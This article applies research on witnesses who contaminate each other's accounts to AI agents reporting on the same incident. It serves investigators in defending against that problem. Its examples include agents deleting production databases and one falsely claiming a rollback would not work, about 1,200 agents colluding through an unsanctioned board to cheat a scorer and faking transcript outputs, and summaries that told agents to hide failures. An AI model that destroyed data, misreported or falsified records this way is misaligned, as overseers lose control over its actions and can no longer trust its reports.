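# Preventing cross-contamination when multiple AI agents report on the same events

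## Why agreeing reports may not be independent

In the study of witness evidence, a report is contaminated when it includes details that its author learned from another report or a questioner rather than observed directly. Contamination matters because people treat agreement between reports as support for what the reports claim. This support, called corroboration, is strong when the reports are independent, meaning that neither influenced the other and their errors have no common cause. Without independence, agreement can provide little or no support. Police officers, courts and psychologists know this problem from human witnesses who talk to each other before anyone interviews them. The same problem arises now that companies run several AI agents on the same systems and, when something breaks, ask them what happened.

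### Agents, contexts and transcripts

An AI agent here means a language model that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software carries out the actions the model writes, such as a database command, and returns the results as text. At each step the model works from its training and its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. Instructions, file contents, command results and messages from other agents all enter the context in the same form. A log line that an agent read for itself can sit just above another agent's remark about the same log, and the agent may not distinguish the two in a later report.

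Some of the agents a company runs exchange messages. Others don't, but they read and write the same files or notes, which engineers call shared memory. Many systems also have a coordinator, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* as an agent that splits a job into sub-tasks, hands them to specialists and merges the results. The specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so they may depend on the coordinator to learn about one another's work.

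The software can store a full transcript of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. Engineers already read these transcripts to check tests of agents, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the practice in detail. A report, by contrast, is a statement of what happened that the model generates when a person or another agent asks for one.

Agents routinely write reports such as status notes and handovers, and a monitor (an AI model that checks other agents' activity during or soon after the work) may ask an agent to account for a particular action. Other requests come after an incident, when a human or AI reviewer goes through reports and transcripts to judge what happened. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones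 in depth. An investigation can involve a lot of material. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts to go through when they studied how OpenAI's agents came to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Even a single agent's report needs care. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent fluently confessed that it had guessed and had acted without permission. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that AI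 systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation, and that agents can lean towards what will appease the user. The confession may well be accurate, but Crane's question was part of the context that produced it. In a clearer case from 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data manually.

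### Three reports of a deleted table

In one hypothetical case, a company loses its customer table at 02:14, while five AI agents are working. The deployment agent releases new software, and a coordinator assigns tasks and circulates summaries. The others are a database agent, a support agent and a billing agent. In the morning, these three each tell the investigator that the deployment agent ran a cleanup script that deleted the table.

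The database agent saw the command in the database's activity log. The support agent only read the database agent's message about it in a shared channel at 02:20, and at 02:40 the billing agent read a summary that the coordinator had written from that message. All three reports therefore rest on one observation, though a naive reader would count three witnesses. If the database agent misread the log, all three reports are wrong.

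People tend to count agreeing reports as separate evidence even when the reports aren't independent. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in conclusions drawn from a false consensus as in those drawn from a true one, which rested on independent primary sources. They considered whether the sources agreed but gave little thought to why.

A report can also mix what an agent observed with what it repeated from another source. If the support agent had seen customers' logins fail from 02:14, its report would independently support the database agent's account of when the deletion happened, but it would still add no evidence about who ran the script. An investigator therefore has to judge the independence of each detail separately.

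### Five reasons for agreement

Two reports may agree because both agents correctly observed what happened, one copied the other, both relied on the same faulty source, both made the same kind of error, or the two colluded. Their agreement counts fully as corroboration only in the first case.

If the billing agent had found the command in the deployment server's records before reading any message about it, the investigator would have two independent observations. Such agreement can be persuasive even when each source is weak on its own, because a false story has many possible versions and two sources that err separately will seldom produce the same one. Agreement on specific details is the most persuasive. Anybody might guess that a script was to blame, but few would guess its name and the minute it ran. Statisticians measure how strongly a report supports a claim by comparing how probable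 the report is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

The support agent's report is a copy. It may be true, but its agreement with the database agent's report adds no evidence, because the support agent would have given the same account even if the database agent had been wrong. People do something similar without intending to. After learning what someone else remembers, they tend to report memories more like that person's, which psychologists call memory conformity.

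Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a fitting name. Other agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The false belief spread through the file without any message, even between models from different companies.

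Two agents can also work entirely separately and still rely on the same faulty source. For example, the deployment agent and a human engineer might use the same service account, and the database's log might record every command from that account under the deployment agent's name. Any number of agents could then read the log separately and accurately, and all of them would blame the deployment agent for something the engineer did. A second reading of the log can catch a misreading, but not a mistake in the log itself. Reid and colleagues list shared accounts among the reasons organisations fail to trace an agent's action to an accountable person.

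Agents can also make the same error from different evidence, which is harder to spot. Suppose one agent finds a cleanup script on the night's schedule, and another finds that the deployment agent edited the script the day before. Neither has seen the script run, but both models assume that it did and report that it ran. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition monoculture and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents influence each other as they interact. They give the hypothetical example of a bank-fraud system in which five agents built on one model all miss a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree.

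Such shared errors appear to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and more so when both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a benchmark question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

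Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims separately. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. In one set of measurements, it lowered the error correlation (how far two sources tend to be wrong on the same items, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always together) from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of measurement it rose slightly. This is because two fairly inaccurate models will often be wrong together by chance alone. All these figures come from exam questions and prepared claims, so they give grounds for suspecting that agents share errors, but they don't estimate how often two agents would misreport a real incident in the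 same way.

Finally, agents may agree on what the record will show. The closest example is in Greenblatt's account of the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Among other things, they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the agent ran another. More than 96 of the transcripts available to investigators, over 7%, contained deliberately false tool outputs, though the ones investigators saw were easily noticed trials of the technique. The agents' main target was an automatic scorer, and according to Greenblatt they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Agents have therefore cooperated to falsify records, but the idea that they would agree on a false story for an investigator is an inference from this incident and from what human suspects do.

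### How agents differ from human witnesses

An investigator can only ask a human witness what they overheard, but can learn far more about what an agent was exposed to by reading its logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says the log of an agent's model should contain the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning, and its actions and outputs, all with timestamps and identifiers. The investigator can use such a log to establish that the database agent's message entered the support agent's context at 02:20, before the support agent first mentioned a script.

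The logs have gaps, partly because companies delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Information about one event is also scattered across several agents' contexts, which Reid and colleagues name as the main obstacle to finding out which agent caused an outcome. Ezell and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. If the support agent's reasoning never mentions the 02:20 message, that is only weak evidence that the message had no influence.

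Investigators can question an agent from a saved copy of its earlier context. They can't do this with people, because questioning a witness can change what the witness later remembers, and nobody can restore the earlier memory. An investigator who holds the support agent's context can copy it, cut the copy off at 02:19 and ask about the deletion. If the answer describes the failed logins but doesn't mention a script, that detail probably came from the message. A re-run, meaning a new answer generated from a saved context in this way, requires the same model version and surrounding software, which Ezell and colleagues want developers to make available to investigators when an incident is serious enough. It must also be repeated, because models generate text partly at random and the same context can yield different answers. Ezell and colleagues propose reconstruction for finding the causes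 of incidents, and using it to catch borrowed details extends their proposal.

In other respects agents make worse witnesses than people. Dismissal and legal liability do not deter them, as Reid and colleagues note, so the threat of punishment for false testimony has no obvious equivalent. The larger difference is that a company can run many agents from one specification, and a flaw in that specification then appears in all of them, even if each has its own context. Even models from rival companies make more similar errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, but if more accurate models share more of their errors, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language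 Models* found, greater accuracy is unlikely to have solved the problem in newer ones. Separate contexts can stop agents from copying each other, as separate interview rooms do for human witnesses, but three instances of one model may still misread the same log line in the same way.

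## What experiments with human co-witnesses found

Details that witnesses picked up from one another have misled several major police investigations. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb in a rented truck. Three employees were in the shop when he rented it, and one confidently told investigators that a second man had come with him. The other two did not mention this man at first, but after the three had talked, they remembered him too. Gabbert, Wright and colleagues recount in *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (2012) that police then ran a costly hunt for an accomplice who, the FBI now believes, did not exist. Months later the confident witness accepted that he might have been thinking of another customer.

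After the murder of Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in 2003, police kept the witnesses together in a small room. One of them mentioned that the killer had worn a camouflage military jacket. Several witnesses then described the jacket to officers, who put the description in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed the killer in a grey hooded sweatshirt, so the witnesses had most likely copied one person's mistake.

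An identification can spread in the same way. *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, gives an example from the investigation into the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando. Police put their suspect, Barry George, in a line-up, and only one of the first 16 witnesses picked him out. She shared a taxi home with other witnesses, and they discussed her choice. One of these witnesses had been too unsure to choose anyone at the line-up, but afterwards she said she was 95% sure about George. A jury convicted George, but another acquitted him at a retrial in 2008.

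Witnesses to a crime often discuss it with each other. In an Australian survey that Gabbert and colleagues cite, 86% of students who had seen a crime alongside other people said they had discussed it with another witness. In a British survey of people who had attended line-ups, most had seen the crime with others present, and more than half of these had talked to a fellow witness. The true figures may be higher, because witnesses sometimes forget that they talked.

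### Showing each witness a different event

In a real case, it is hard to prove that one witness borrowed a detail from another, because nobody has a full record of what each person saw. Psychologists avoid this problem by controlling what each participant sees and hears. In some experiments, two people look at a long series of pictures and then answer questions aloud, one after the other, while the researchers measure how much the first answer influences the second. In others, the partner is a confederate, who works for the researchers and mentions prepared errors in conversation. Researchers can also leave out the partner and tell participants what other witnesses supposedly said.

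The most informative design gives each member of a pair a different version of an event without telling them that the versions differ. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed each member a video of the same simulated crime, filmed from a different angle and including details that the other video did not. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while control pairs were not allowed to. Afterwards every participant recalled the event alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71% reported at least one of two details that they could only have got from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30. In their review *Memory at the Sharp End*, Hope and Gabbert note that 60% of participants in this experiment also attributed guilt for a crime they had not seen.

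The 71% is a share of people, not of the details they reported. The borrowed details were true, since the partner had seen them on the other video, but the two accounts were no longer independent. An interviewer who compared the accounts would have counted two witnesses to something that only one of them saw.

Later experiments made the two versions contradict each other, so that a participant who reported a detail from their partner's version also misreported their own. In the MORI technique, two films play on the same screen at once, and polarised glasses that look like ordinary sunglasses let each viewer see only one. A thief's cap might be red for one viewer and black for the other. The viewers sit side by side and believe they are watching the same film. They then answer questions together, including some about the conflicting details, before each takes a memory test alone.

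Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues (2019), in *Eyewitness Memory Distortion Following Co-Witness Discussion*, repeated a MORI experiment with 486 people in Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Poland, Portugal, Turkey and the United Kingdom. In all ten samples, participants often gave an answer on the final test that they had heard from their partner but not seen for themselves. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on one country's manners or one laboratory's methods.

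Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024), in *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, found a similar result with 36 pairs who watched a film at home and discussed it by video call. On the final test, participants correctly answered 74% of questions about details they had not discussed, but only 38% when their partner had given them a conflicting version. The gap between these averages, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g), was 1.17, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. In national samples tested with the original technique, g ranged from 1.01 in Colombia to 2.97 in Japan.

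Participants later correctly answered 84% of the questions on which they had disputed their partner's version during the call, but only 17% of those on which they had let it pass. Ito and colleagues saw the same pattern. The researchers did not decide who objected, so these results don't show that objecting protects memory. The pattern may instead arise because people who remember a detail clearly are more likely both to object and to answer correctly later. In some other experiments, discussion reduced errors, as Saraiva and Garrido found in *Misinformation in social interaction* (2024).

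### Why witnesses adopt each other's details

A witness may repeat someone else's detail to avoid a disagreement, because the other person seems to remember better, or because the witness now remembers seeing it. Wright and colleagues call these processes normative influence, informational influence and memory distortion. An interviewer needs to know which occurred, because a witness who was only being polite can still give an honest account in private, but one with a false memory will sincerely repeat the other person's detail even then.

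Baron, Vandello and Brunsman separated politeness from trust in a 1996 experiment. Participants picked a culprit from a line-up alongside a confederate who chose the wrong person. When the task was easy enough that most participants would have known the right answer, many still agreed with the confederate if the researchers had said that the results were only pilot data. Fewer agreed if they believed that police and courts would use the results. When the task was hard, these higher stakes made participants more likely to agree with the confederate. People who badly want to be right but doubt their own memory have good reason to rely on someone who seems to know. Reminding an unsure witness how much is at stake could therefore make contamination worse.

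Politeness does not seem to be the only reason people conform. In an experiment by Reysen (2005), participants who had answered in a group kept giving the group's errors when tested alone. They might still have wanted to look consistent with their public answers, so Wright and three other psychologists compared answers given in secret with answers given in public, and found large effects in both.

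Many experiments show that people weigh a co-witness's memory against their own. In 2007 Gabbert, Memon and Wright gave all participants the same time to look at a picture, but told some that they had looked for half as long as their partner and others that they had looked for twice as long. Those who believed they had looked for less time were more likely to adopt their partner's details. People are also more likely to adopt details from a confident partner, which may explain how one confident employee in Oklahoma City persuaded two colleagues.

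Researchers found the same tendency outside the laboratory, on a beach in Florida. A man working with the researchers asked one member of a group for the time and walked away. The researchers then asked two members of the group, one after the other, to pick him out of a set of photographs that did not include him. Among those who answered second, bystanders were more than twice as likely to copy the first answer as people who had spoken to the man.

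Speaking first may also give a witness influence over the others' accounts. Hewitt, Kane and Garry (2013), in *Speaking order predicts memory conformity after accounting for exposure to misinformation*, found a link between speaking order and conformity in data from five experiments. The order may partly reflect confidence, since people who believe they have the better memory tend to raise details first.

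This trust is often misplaced. Hope and Gabbert describe one experiment in which people followed a source that was always wrong as readily as one that was wrong a third of the time. This may be because people turn to others only when they are very unsure, and then do not check how reliable the source is. People can also give up a correct memory. In research that Kękuś and colleagues cite, some participants remembered a detail differently from their partner but gave the partner's answer anyway. Up to 58% of them said they did so because they lacked confidence in their own memory, and 42% because they thought their partner knew better.

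Some witnesses even come to remember seeing the detail. Psychologists call this a source-monitoring error, in which a person remembers information but forgets where it came from. People forget sources faster than they forget the information. Conversations between witnesses make such errors more likely because they usually take place soon after the event and often at the scene, so a memory of the conversation can closely resemble a memory of the event.

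To measure how often this happens, Gabbert, Memon and Wright gave participants in the 2007 experiment their own written accounts to mark up. Participants circled anything they had heard from their partner but had not seen, and underlined anything whose source they could not remember. They correctly circled about half of the errors they had picked up from their partners, but attributed about half to their own observation. The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because unmarked details counted as the participant's own observations, so carelessness could look like a false memory.

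Other experiments had different results. Gabbert and colleagues report that when Paterson and colleagues interviewed participants a week after a discussion, they correctly identified the source of borrowed details only 43% of the time. *Reevaluating the potency of the memory conformity effect* (Bodner, Musch and Azad, 2009) found that participants credited most such details mainly to their true source. The share of details credited correctly probably depends on how long researchers wait and how they ask.

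False memories do occur, however. Meade and Roediger had a confederate name objects that had not been in a picture of a room. When asked later, many participants said they could actually recollect seeing a substantial number of these objects there. Asking witnesses to leave out details they only heard about will therefore remove some borrowed details but miss others, and the witnesses cannot tell which they have missed.

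### How interviewers carry details between witnesses

An interviewer who has spoken to one witness can pass details to the next, contaminating the second account even if the witnesses never meet. This happened in the McMartin preschool case in California in the 1980s, where interviewers questioned children about suspected abuse. When one child did not remember a game, the interviewer replied, "Everybody remembered that game. Let's see if we can figure it out." Interviewers also praised children who gave the desired answers and insulted those who did not. Many of the children eventually reported abuse, but the prosecutions ended without a conviction.

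The McMartin interviews combined several kinds of pressure, so they can't show how much the claims about other children mattered. Laboratory experiments have tested the effect of such claims separately. When a questioner gave participants a wrong account of another witness's answer, they were significantly more likely to give that answer than participants who had heard nothing about other witnesses. They were least accurate when the question itself also suggested the wrong answer. In a related experiment, participants got the information directly from another witness, and the effect was still present 48 hours later.

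An interviewer can also pass on another witness's judgement about who was responsible. Hope and Gabbert describe an experiment in which Thorley and Rushton-Woods showed people a simulated accident involving two men. Fewer than 2% blamed either man when nobody had mentioned blame. After reading a statement in which another witness blamed one of them, 37% blamed the same man.

Feedback can change a witness's confidence too. Skagerberg and Wright showed students a film of a phone theft, followed by a line-up from which the thief was missing, so every choice was wrong. The researchers then told them what percentage of other people had made the same choice. Students who heard that 97% of police officers had agreed with them rated their memories much more highly than students who heard that only 4% had. When the other people were schoolchildren, the percentage made no difference, apparently because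 the students thought children's memories were poor.

By analogy, an AI agent that gathers reports can suggest answers the way a bad interviewer does. If the coordinator in the deleted-table example asks the billing agent to confirm that the deployment agent ran a cleanup script, the question puts both a culprit and a method into the billing agent's context. The billing agent's answer may then match the database agent's report even though the two agents never exchanged a message.

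### Whether the source or the repetition matters more

Researchers disagree about whether talking with a fellow witness contaminates a person's account more than reading that witness's report. In a 2004 experiment by Gabbert and colleagues, some participants heard four misleading details from a confederate in conversation, and others read the same details in an account supposedly written by an earlier participant. The conversation group was more likely to repeat the details. But Bodner and colleagues found that people who discussed a video were no more likely to report details they had not witnessed than people who read another participant's report.

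*Are co-witnesses special?* (2014) compared the influence of a fellow witness with that of an interviewer. Across two experiments, it found no evidence that the fellow witness had more influence, and participants were worse at remembering which details had come from the interviewer. There was also some evidence that hearing a false detail from both did more harm than hearing it from either one. Conversation may therefore strengthen contamination, but contamination can happen without it. For AI agents, which mostly exchange text, the experiments with written reports are the closer comparison.

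Earlier experiments seemed to show that a false detail is more convincing when several people report it. But each additional witness also repeated the detail, so the effect could have come from either the number of witnesses or the number of repetitions. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase ...*, separated the two. Participants watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews, which came from either one witness or three. The false details appeared either once or in all three interviews.

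When the false details appeared three times instead of once, accuracy on the questions about them fell from 56% to 46%, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. The number of witnesses made no difference. In a second experiment, actresses who looked and sounded different gave the interviews on video, so that participants could easily tell the witnesses apart. The number of witnesses still had no effect, while repetition lowered accuracy in one of two comparisons.

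O'Donnell and colleagues combined their results with earlier research and estimated an effect of g = 0.38 for repetition and −0.01 for additional witnesses. The repetition estimate draws on 12 studies, but the estimate for additional witnesses draws on only two research projects with very similar designs. Neither project let participants talk to the witnesses, so live discussion with several people might have a different effect. Still, the findings fit earlier evidence that people pay little attention to whether agreeing sources are independent. A claim seems to become more credible simply by becoming familiar, even when the same person keeps repeating it.

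The same experiments show why a witness's confidence is a poor test for contamination. On details that the interviews had not distorted, more confident participants were also more accurate. On distorted details, accuracy in the first experiment stayed close to chance however confident participants were, and in the second experiment only the most confident answers were clearly better than guesses.

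This research is part of a much larger literature on the misinformation effect, in which misleading information from any source makes people's later reports of an event less accurate. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combined 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.735. Many experiments deliver the false information in a written account, so this figure is not specific to fellow witnesses. The results also varied so much that the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a group of related phenomena. The average is good evidence that later information can distort reports, but it is little help in predicting how much a particular conversation will distort a particular report.

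### Warning witnesses after exposure

Investigators can prevent much of this contamination by separating witnesses before they talk, but they often arrive too late. Wright and colleagues recommend that police at least ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other and, if they have, not treat their memories as independent evidence. Police can also warn witnesses that what they heard from others may be wrong, and ask them to report only what they remember for themselves.

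Such warnings have a mixed record. Paterson and colleagues warned participants a week after they had discussed a mock crime, and 28% still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32% of those who were not warned. In a second experiment, a warning immediately after the discussion did not help significantly either. Bodner and colleagues substantially reduced the number of borrowed details by explicitly telling participants not to report details they remembered only from the other source. According to Hope and Gabbert, warnings given after exposure halved the reporting of misinformation on average across 25 studies, not all of which involved fellow witnesses.

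More thorough warnings seem to work better. Kękuś, Dziubańska and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against misinformation*, compared three methods after pairs had misled each other in a MORI experiment. An extended warning about misinformation eliminated the memory conformity effect. Teaching participants how memory can fail only reduced it, as did showing them that they were personally vulnerable and encouraging them to resist influence. In research on the wider misinformation effect, the most effective warnings tell participants that the researchers gave them false information and explain why. Police usually cannot be so definite, because they do not know which details are false.

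The three processes help explain these differences. A witness who kept quiet out of politeness, or who trusted a partner's memory over their own, may still have the original memory and can return to it after a warning. A witness who has lost track of the source can't follow an instruction to leave out what other people said. If an extended warning can eliminate the effect, many participants in that experiment probably hadn't lost their own memories. In a multiple-choice test, however, some may have just avoided the answer they heard from their partner. The warning would be less useful to a real witness who has to describe an event from memory weeks later.

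Warnings can also do harm, because people who are warned about false information they never received become less accurate about what they saw. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. *Reinforced self-affirmation as a method of reducing the misinformation effect* (2022) points out that this is a serious drawback in practice, because an interviewer can't know whether a witness has met any misinformation. A general warning to every witness may improve the contaminated accounts while worsening the clean ones.

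The same paper tests an alternative: making witnesses more confident in their own memories. In the original version, participants wrote down their greatest achievements and then received flattering results on a memory task. The method reduced the misinformation effect in all three of the paper's experiments, though not among participants who had taken a memory test straight after the event. It would be awkward to use in a police interview, especially if the praise were false, and it can only help witnesses who still have a correct memory.

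The tainted truth effect may be a reason to warn only witnesses who have heard another account. With AI agents, an investigator could use the logs to identify which ones had seen another agent's account. This is reasoning by analogy, since experiments with people cannot show whether a language model would disregard a detail from another account when told to.

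## Finding the routes by which agents share details

Before comparing agents' reports, an investigator has to know which agents had already seen another agent's account. The investigator can use the logs to compile an exposure record, which lists what each agent could read, and did read, about the event before it reported. Compiling this record is analogous to asking human witnesses whether they have talked to each other. The record covers the routes by which agents share details, most of which researchers have tested on AI systems.

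Details can reach an agent through direct messages, shared memory and files, summaries, the wording of a question, or later training on published accounts of the event. Except in training, an agent has read an item once the text enters its context. Software adds some text automatically, such as messages in a channel the agent belongs to, but a file in a shared folder enters the context only when the agent opens it. The investigator should also list items the agent could have opened, because logs have gaps and a missing entry does not prove that the agent never opened a file.

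### Direct messages

A message puts the sender's claim into the recipient's context, often with the sender's name. The recipient can then repeat the claim in its own report, reworded and without the name. Messages are usually the easiest route to trace because the software stores them with their senders and times.

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a false claim spreads through a team by putting it into one agent's context and having an AI judge check the other agents' later responses. Depending on the model, between 17.7% and 40.3% of these responses endorsed the claim or relied on it. All four models were small or old, so current agents may do better. But the result shows why an investigator can't just search reports for matching words, because an agent can rely on a claim without repeating it.

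Details can also carry over from an agent's earlier work. The same researchers marked private details in one task and found that 2.6% to 4.9% of them reappeared in the output of a later task in the same session. The exposure record should therefore go back to the start of the agent's context, even if that was hours before the incident.

### Shared memory and files

Agents can exchange details without sending any messages, as they did through a shared software cache in the Hugging Face incident. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on whether agents would use each other's work without being told that other agents existed. The agents ran in groups of four, each with a short arithmetic task and a store where it could save values under names. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's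 own workspace, but all four agents used the same one, and entries did not show who had written them. Each agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could list the names in the store, read a value, write a value or submit its answer.

Two of the four agents in each group had problems they could solve by themselves, but the other two could not finish alone. In one run, the first of these had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to submit the product, 1326, but neither had the other's number. Each saved its own half in the store, found the other half there and submitted the right answer at its sixth step.

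The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them in 50 groups. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read another agent's entry in all 50 groups, and both members of the pair submitted the right answer in 48. With Claude Sonnet 5, agents read another's entry in only 2 of 50 groups, and with Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. These two models seldom or never saved their halves, so their partners had little or nothing to find. When the researchers put the halves in the store beforehand, both models used them almost every time. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and found broadly the same pattern. Across both versions, an agent listed the store and saw another agent's entry in 501 groups, and in 493 of them an agent went on to read such an entry.

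The researchers then gave each agent a private store and left the instructions unchanged. Both GPT-6 Astra agents submitted the right answer in none of the groups, down from 49 of 50. In another test, they kept the store shared but removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents then read another agent's entry in 1 group instead of 50, because they looked at the store only once, while it was still empty. An ordinary line in an agent's instructions can therefore determine whether it sees another agent's details, so an investigator needs the instructions as well as the store's log.

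The experiment does not show that the agents intended to communicate. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their halves in all 50 groups whether the store was shared or private, which is consistent with keeping notes for themselves. But the agents couldn't tell the two kinds of store apart, so the equal rates don't show what they would have done if they had known about other readers. Only 21 of the 381 paired agents that read another's entry mentioned any other party in their reasoning, and none of those 21 used GPT-6 Astra. This is also weak evidence about intent, because written reasoning can leave things out. Whatever the agents intended, an investigator can't treat their reports as independent.

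The tasks also made the exchange unusually easy. They included the names of the missing values, and agents often saved their results under those names, so a partner knew what to look for. When the second researcher used different task wording, GPT-6 Astra pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 groups. The experiment shows that agents can contaminate each other through a store that nobody presented as shared, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

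In a shared store, one agent's notes can also overwrite another's. In the run described above, the two agents with self-contained problems saved their answers under the same name, and the second answer overwrote the first. When the first agent read back its note, it got the other agent's 77 instead of its own 52. It noticed the mistake and submitted 52 only because it could redo the sum. An agent that had saved a note about a log line might have no way to check it. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend logging every write and read with the agent responsible. An investigator needs this log to detect such a swap, because the store's final contents are not enough.

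### Summaries

A coordinator shortens and rewords the claims it summarizes and often separates them from their sources, so an agent that reads the summary may be unable to tell whether a claim came from one report or four. The summary can also hide disagreement. Mazumder and colleagues found that agents merging messages from several others tended to drop requirements that only a minority had passed on. A coordinator could similarly leave out the one report that contradicts the rest, and every agent that reads the summary would then see a consensus.

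Summaries can weaken a claim as well as drop it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how well a fixed restriction survives when one agent hands work to another. When the handoff mentioned a plan or deadline before the restriction, an AI auditor judged that information was lost in 28.3% of 120 cases. When agents received the restriction directly, the auditor found no losses. The researchers chose these rewordings to test for losses, so the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary summaries lose information.

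When an agent's context is nearly full, the software can also have it write a summary for itself and continue from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looked for rules in such summaries that the earlier record contradicted. AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries and an invented permission in 0.1% to 1.3%. They read only the summaries that automatic rules had flagged, so they may have missed some. The paper also cites an OpenAI report on summaries from training runs that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

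These rates are low, but one bad summary can affect everything an agent does afterwards, because the agent no longer has the original text. An investigator should keep the summary and the context its author had when writing it. The investigator can then use the exposure record to trace each detail to the reports behind the summary, instead of treating the summary as a new source.

### The wording of the question

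A leading question can put details into an agent's answer, as the coordinator's question to the billing agent could. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly agents follow wrong suggestions. It took tasks from six existing benchmarks, five of which let agents use tools, and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each request, such as a guess about which file contained a bug. The suggestion was not an order, and the agents still had everything they needed to solve the original task.

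All five models did worse overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, from 67.4% to 36.0% on a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant, losing between 6% and 16% of its original score on each benchmark. Warning agents about misleading suggestions helped only partly. The experiment measured how well agents solved tasks, not how accurately they reported events. Still, investigators have good reason to leave their theories out of a question, because an agent may follow a theory even when it could have checked it.

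Questions can also change an answer without adding any detail. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that just asking "Are you sure?" often leads a model to change its answer. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites research in which AI systems proposed improvements to an agent's software. Under conditions that included instructions assuming past failures, the systems added protections against failures that had never happened. Asking an agent "What went wrong with the deployment?" may likewise prompt it to find a fault.

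Even wording unrelated to the task can affect what a model reports. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), irrelevant language in a tool's text changed models' reports about their own state. The effect persisted in Gemini and Grok models after researchers told them to ignore that language. Investigators should therefore store the exact text of every question, along with the instructions and messages that came before it. They can easily forget to store their own questions because they ask them after the incident's logs have ended.

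### Later training on published accounts

A developer may train a new version of a model on news stories or incident reports about an event in which an earlier version took part. The new version can then repeat details from those accounts even though they never entered its context, and the transcript will not show where they came from. This matters if an investigator questions an agent months later, after the developer has updated the model.

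Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, it stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson.

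Models sometimes repeated the arson story without the false number, so searching only for that number would miss those cases. Asking models about the claim directly is not a reliable test either. In a related experiment, researchers trained models on false statements about capital cities. Some still preferred the right capital when asked directly, but made more mistakes in a game that relied on the same fact.

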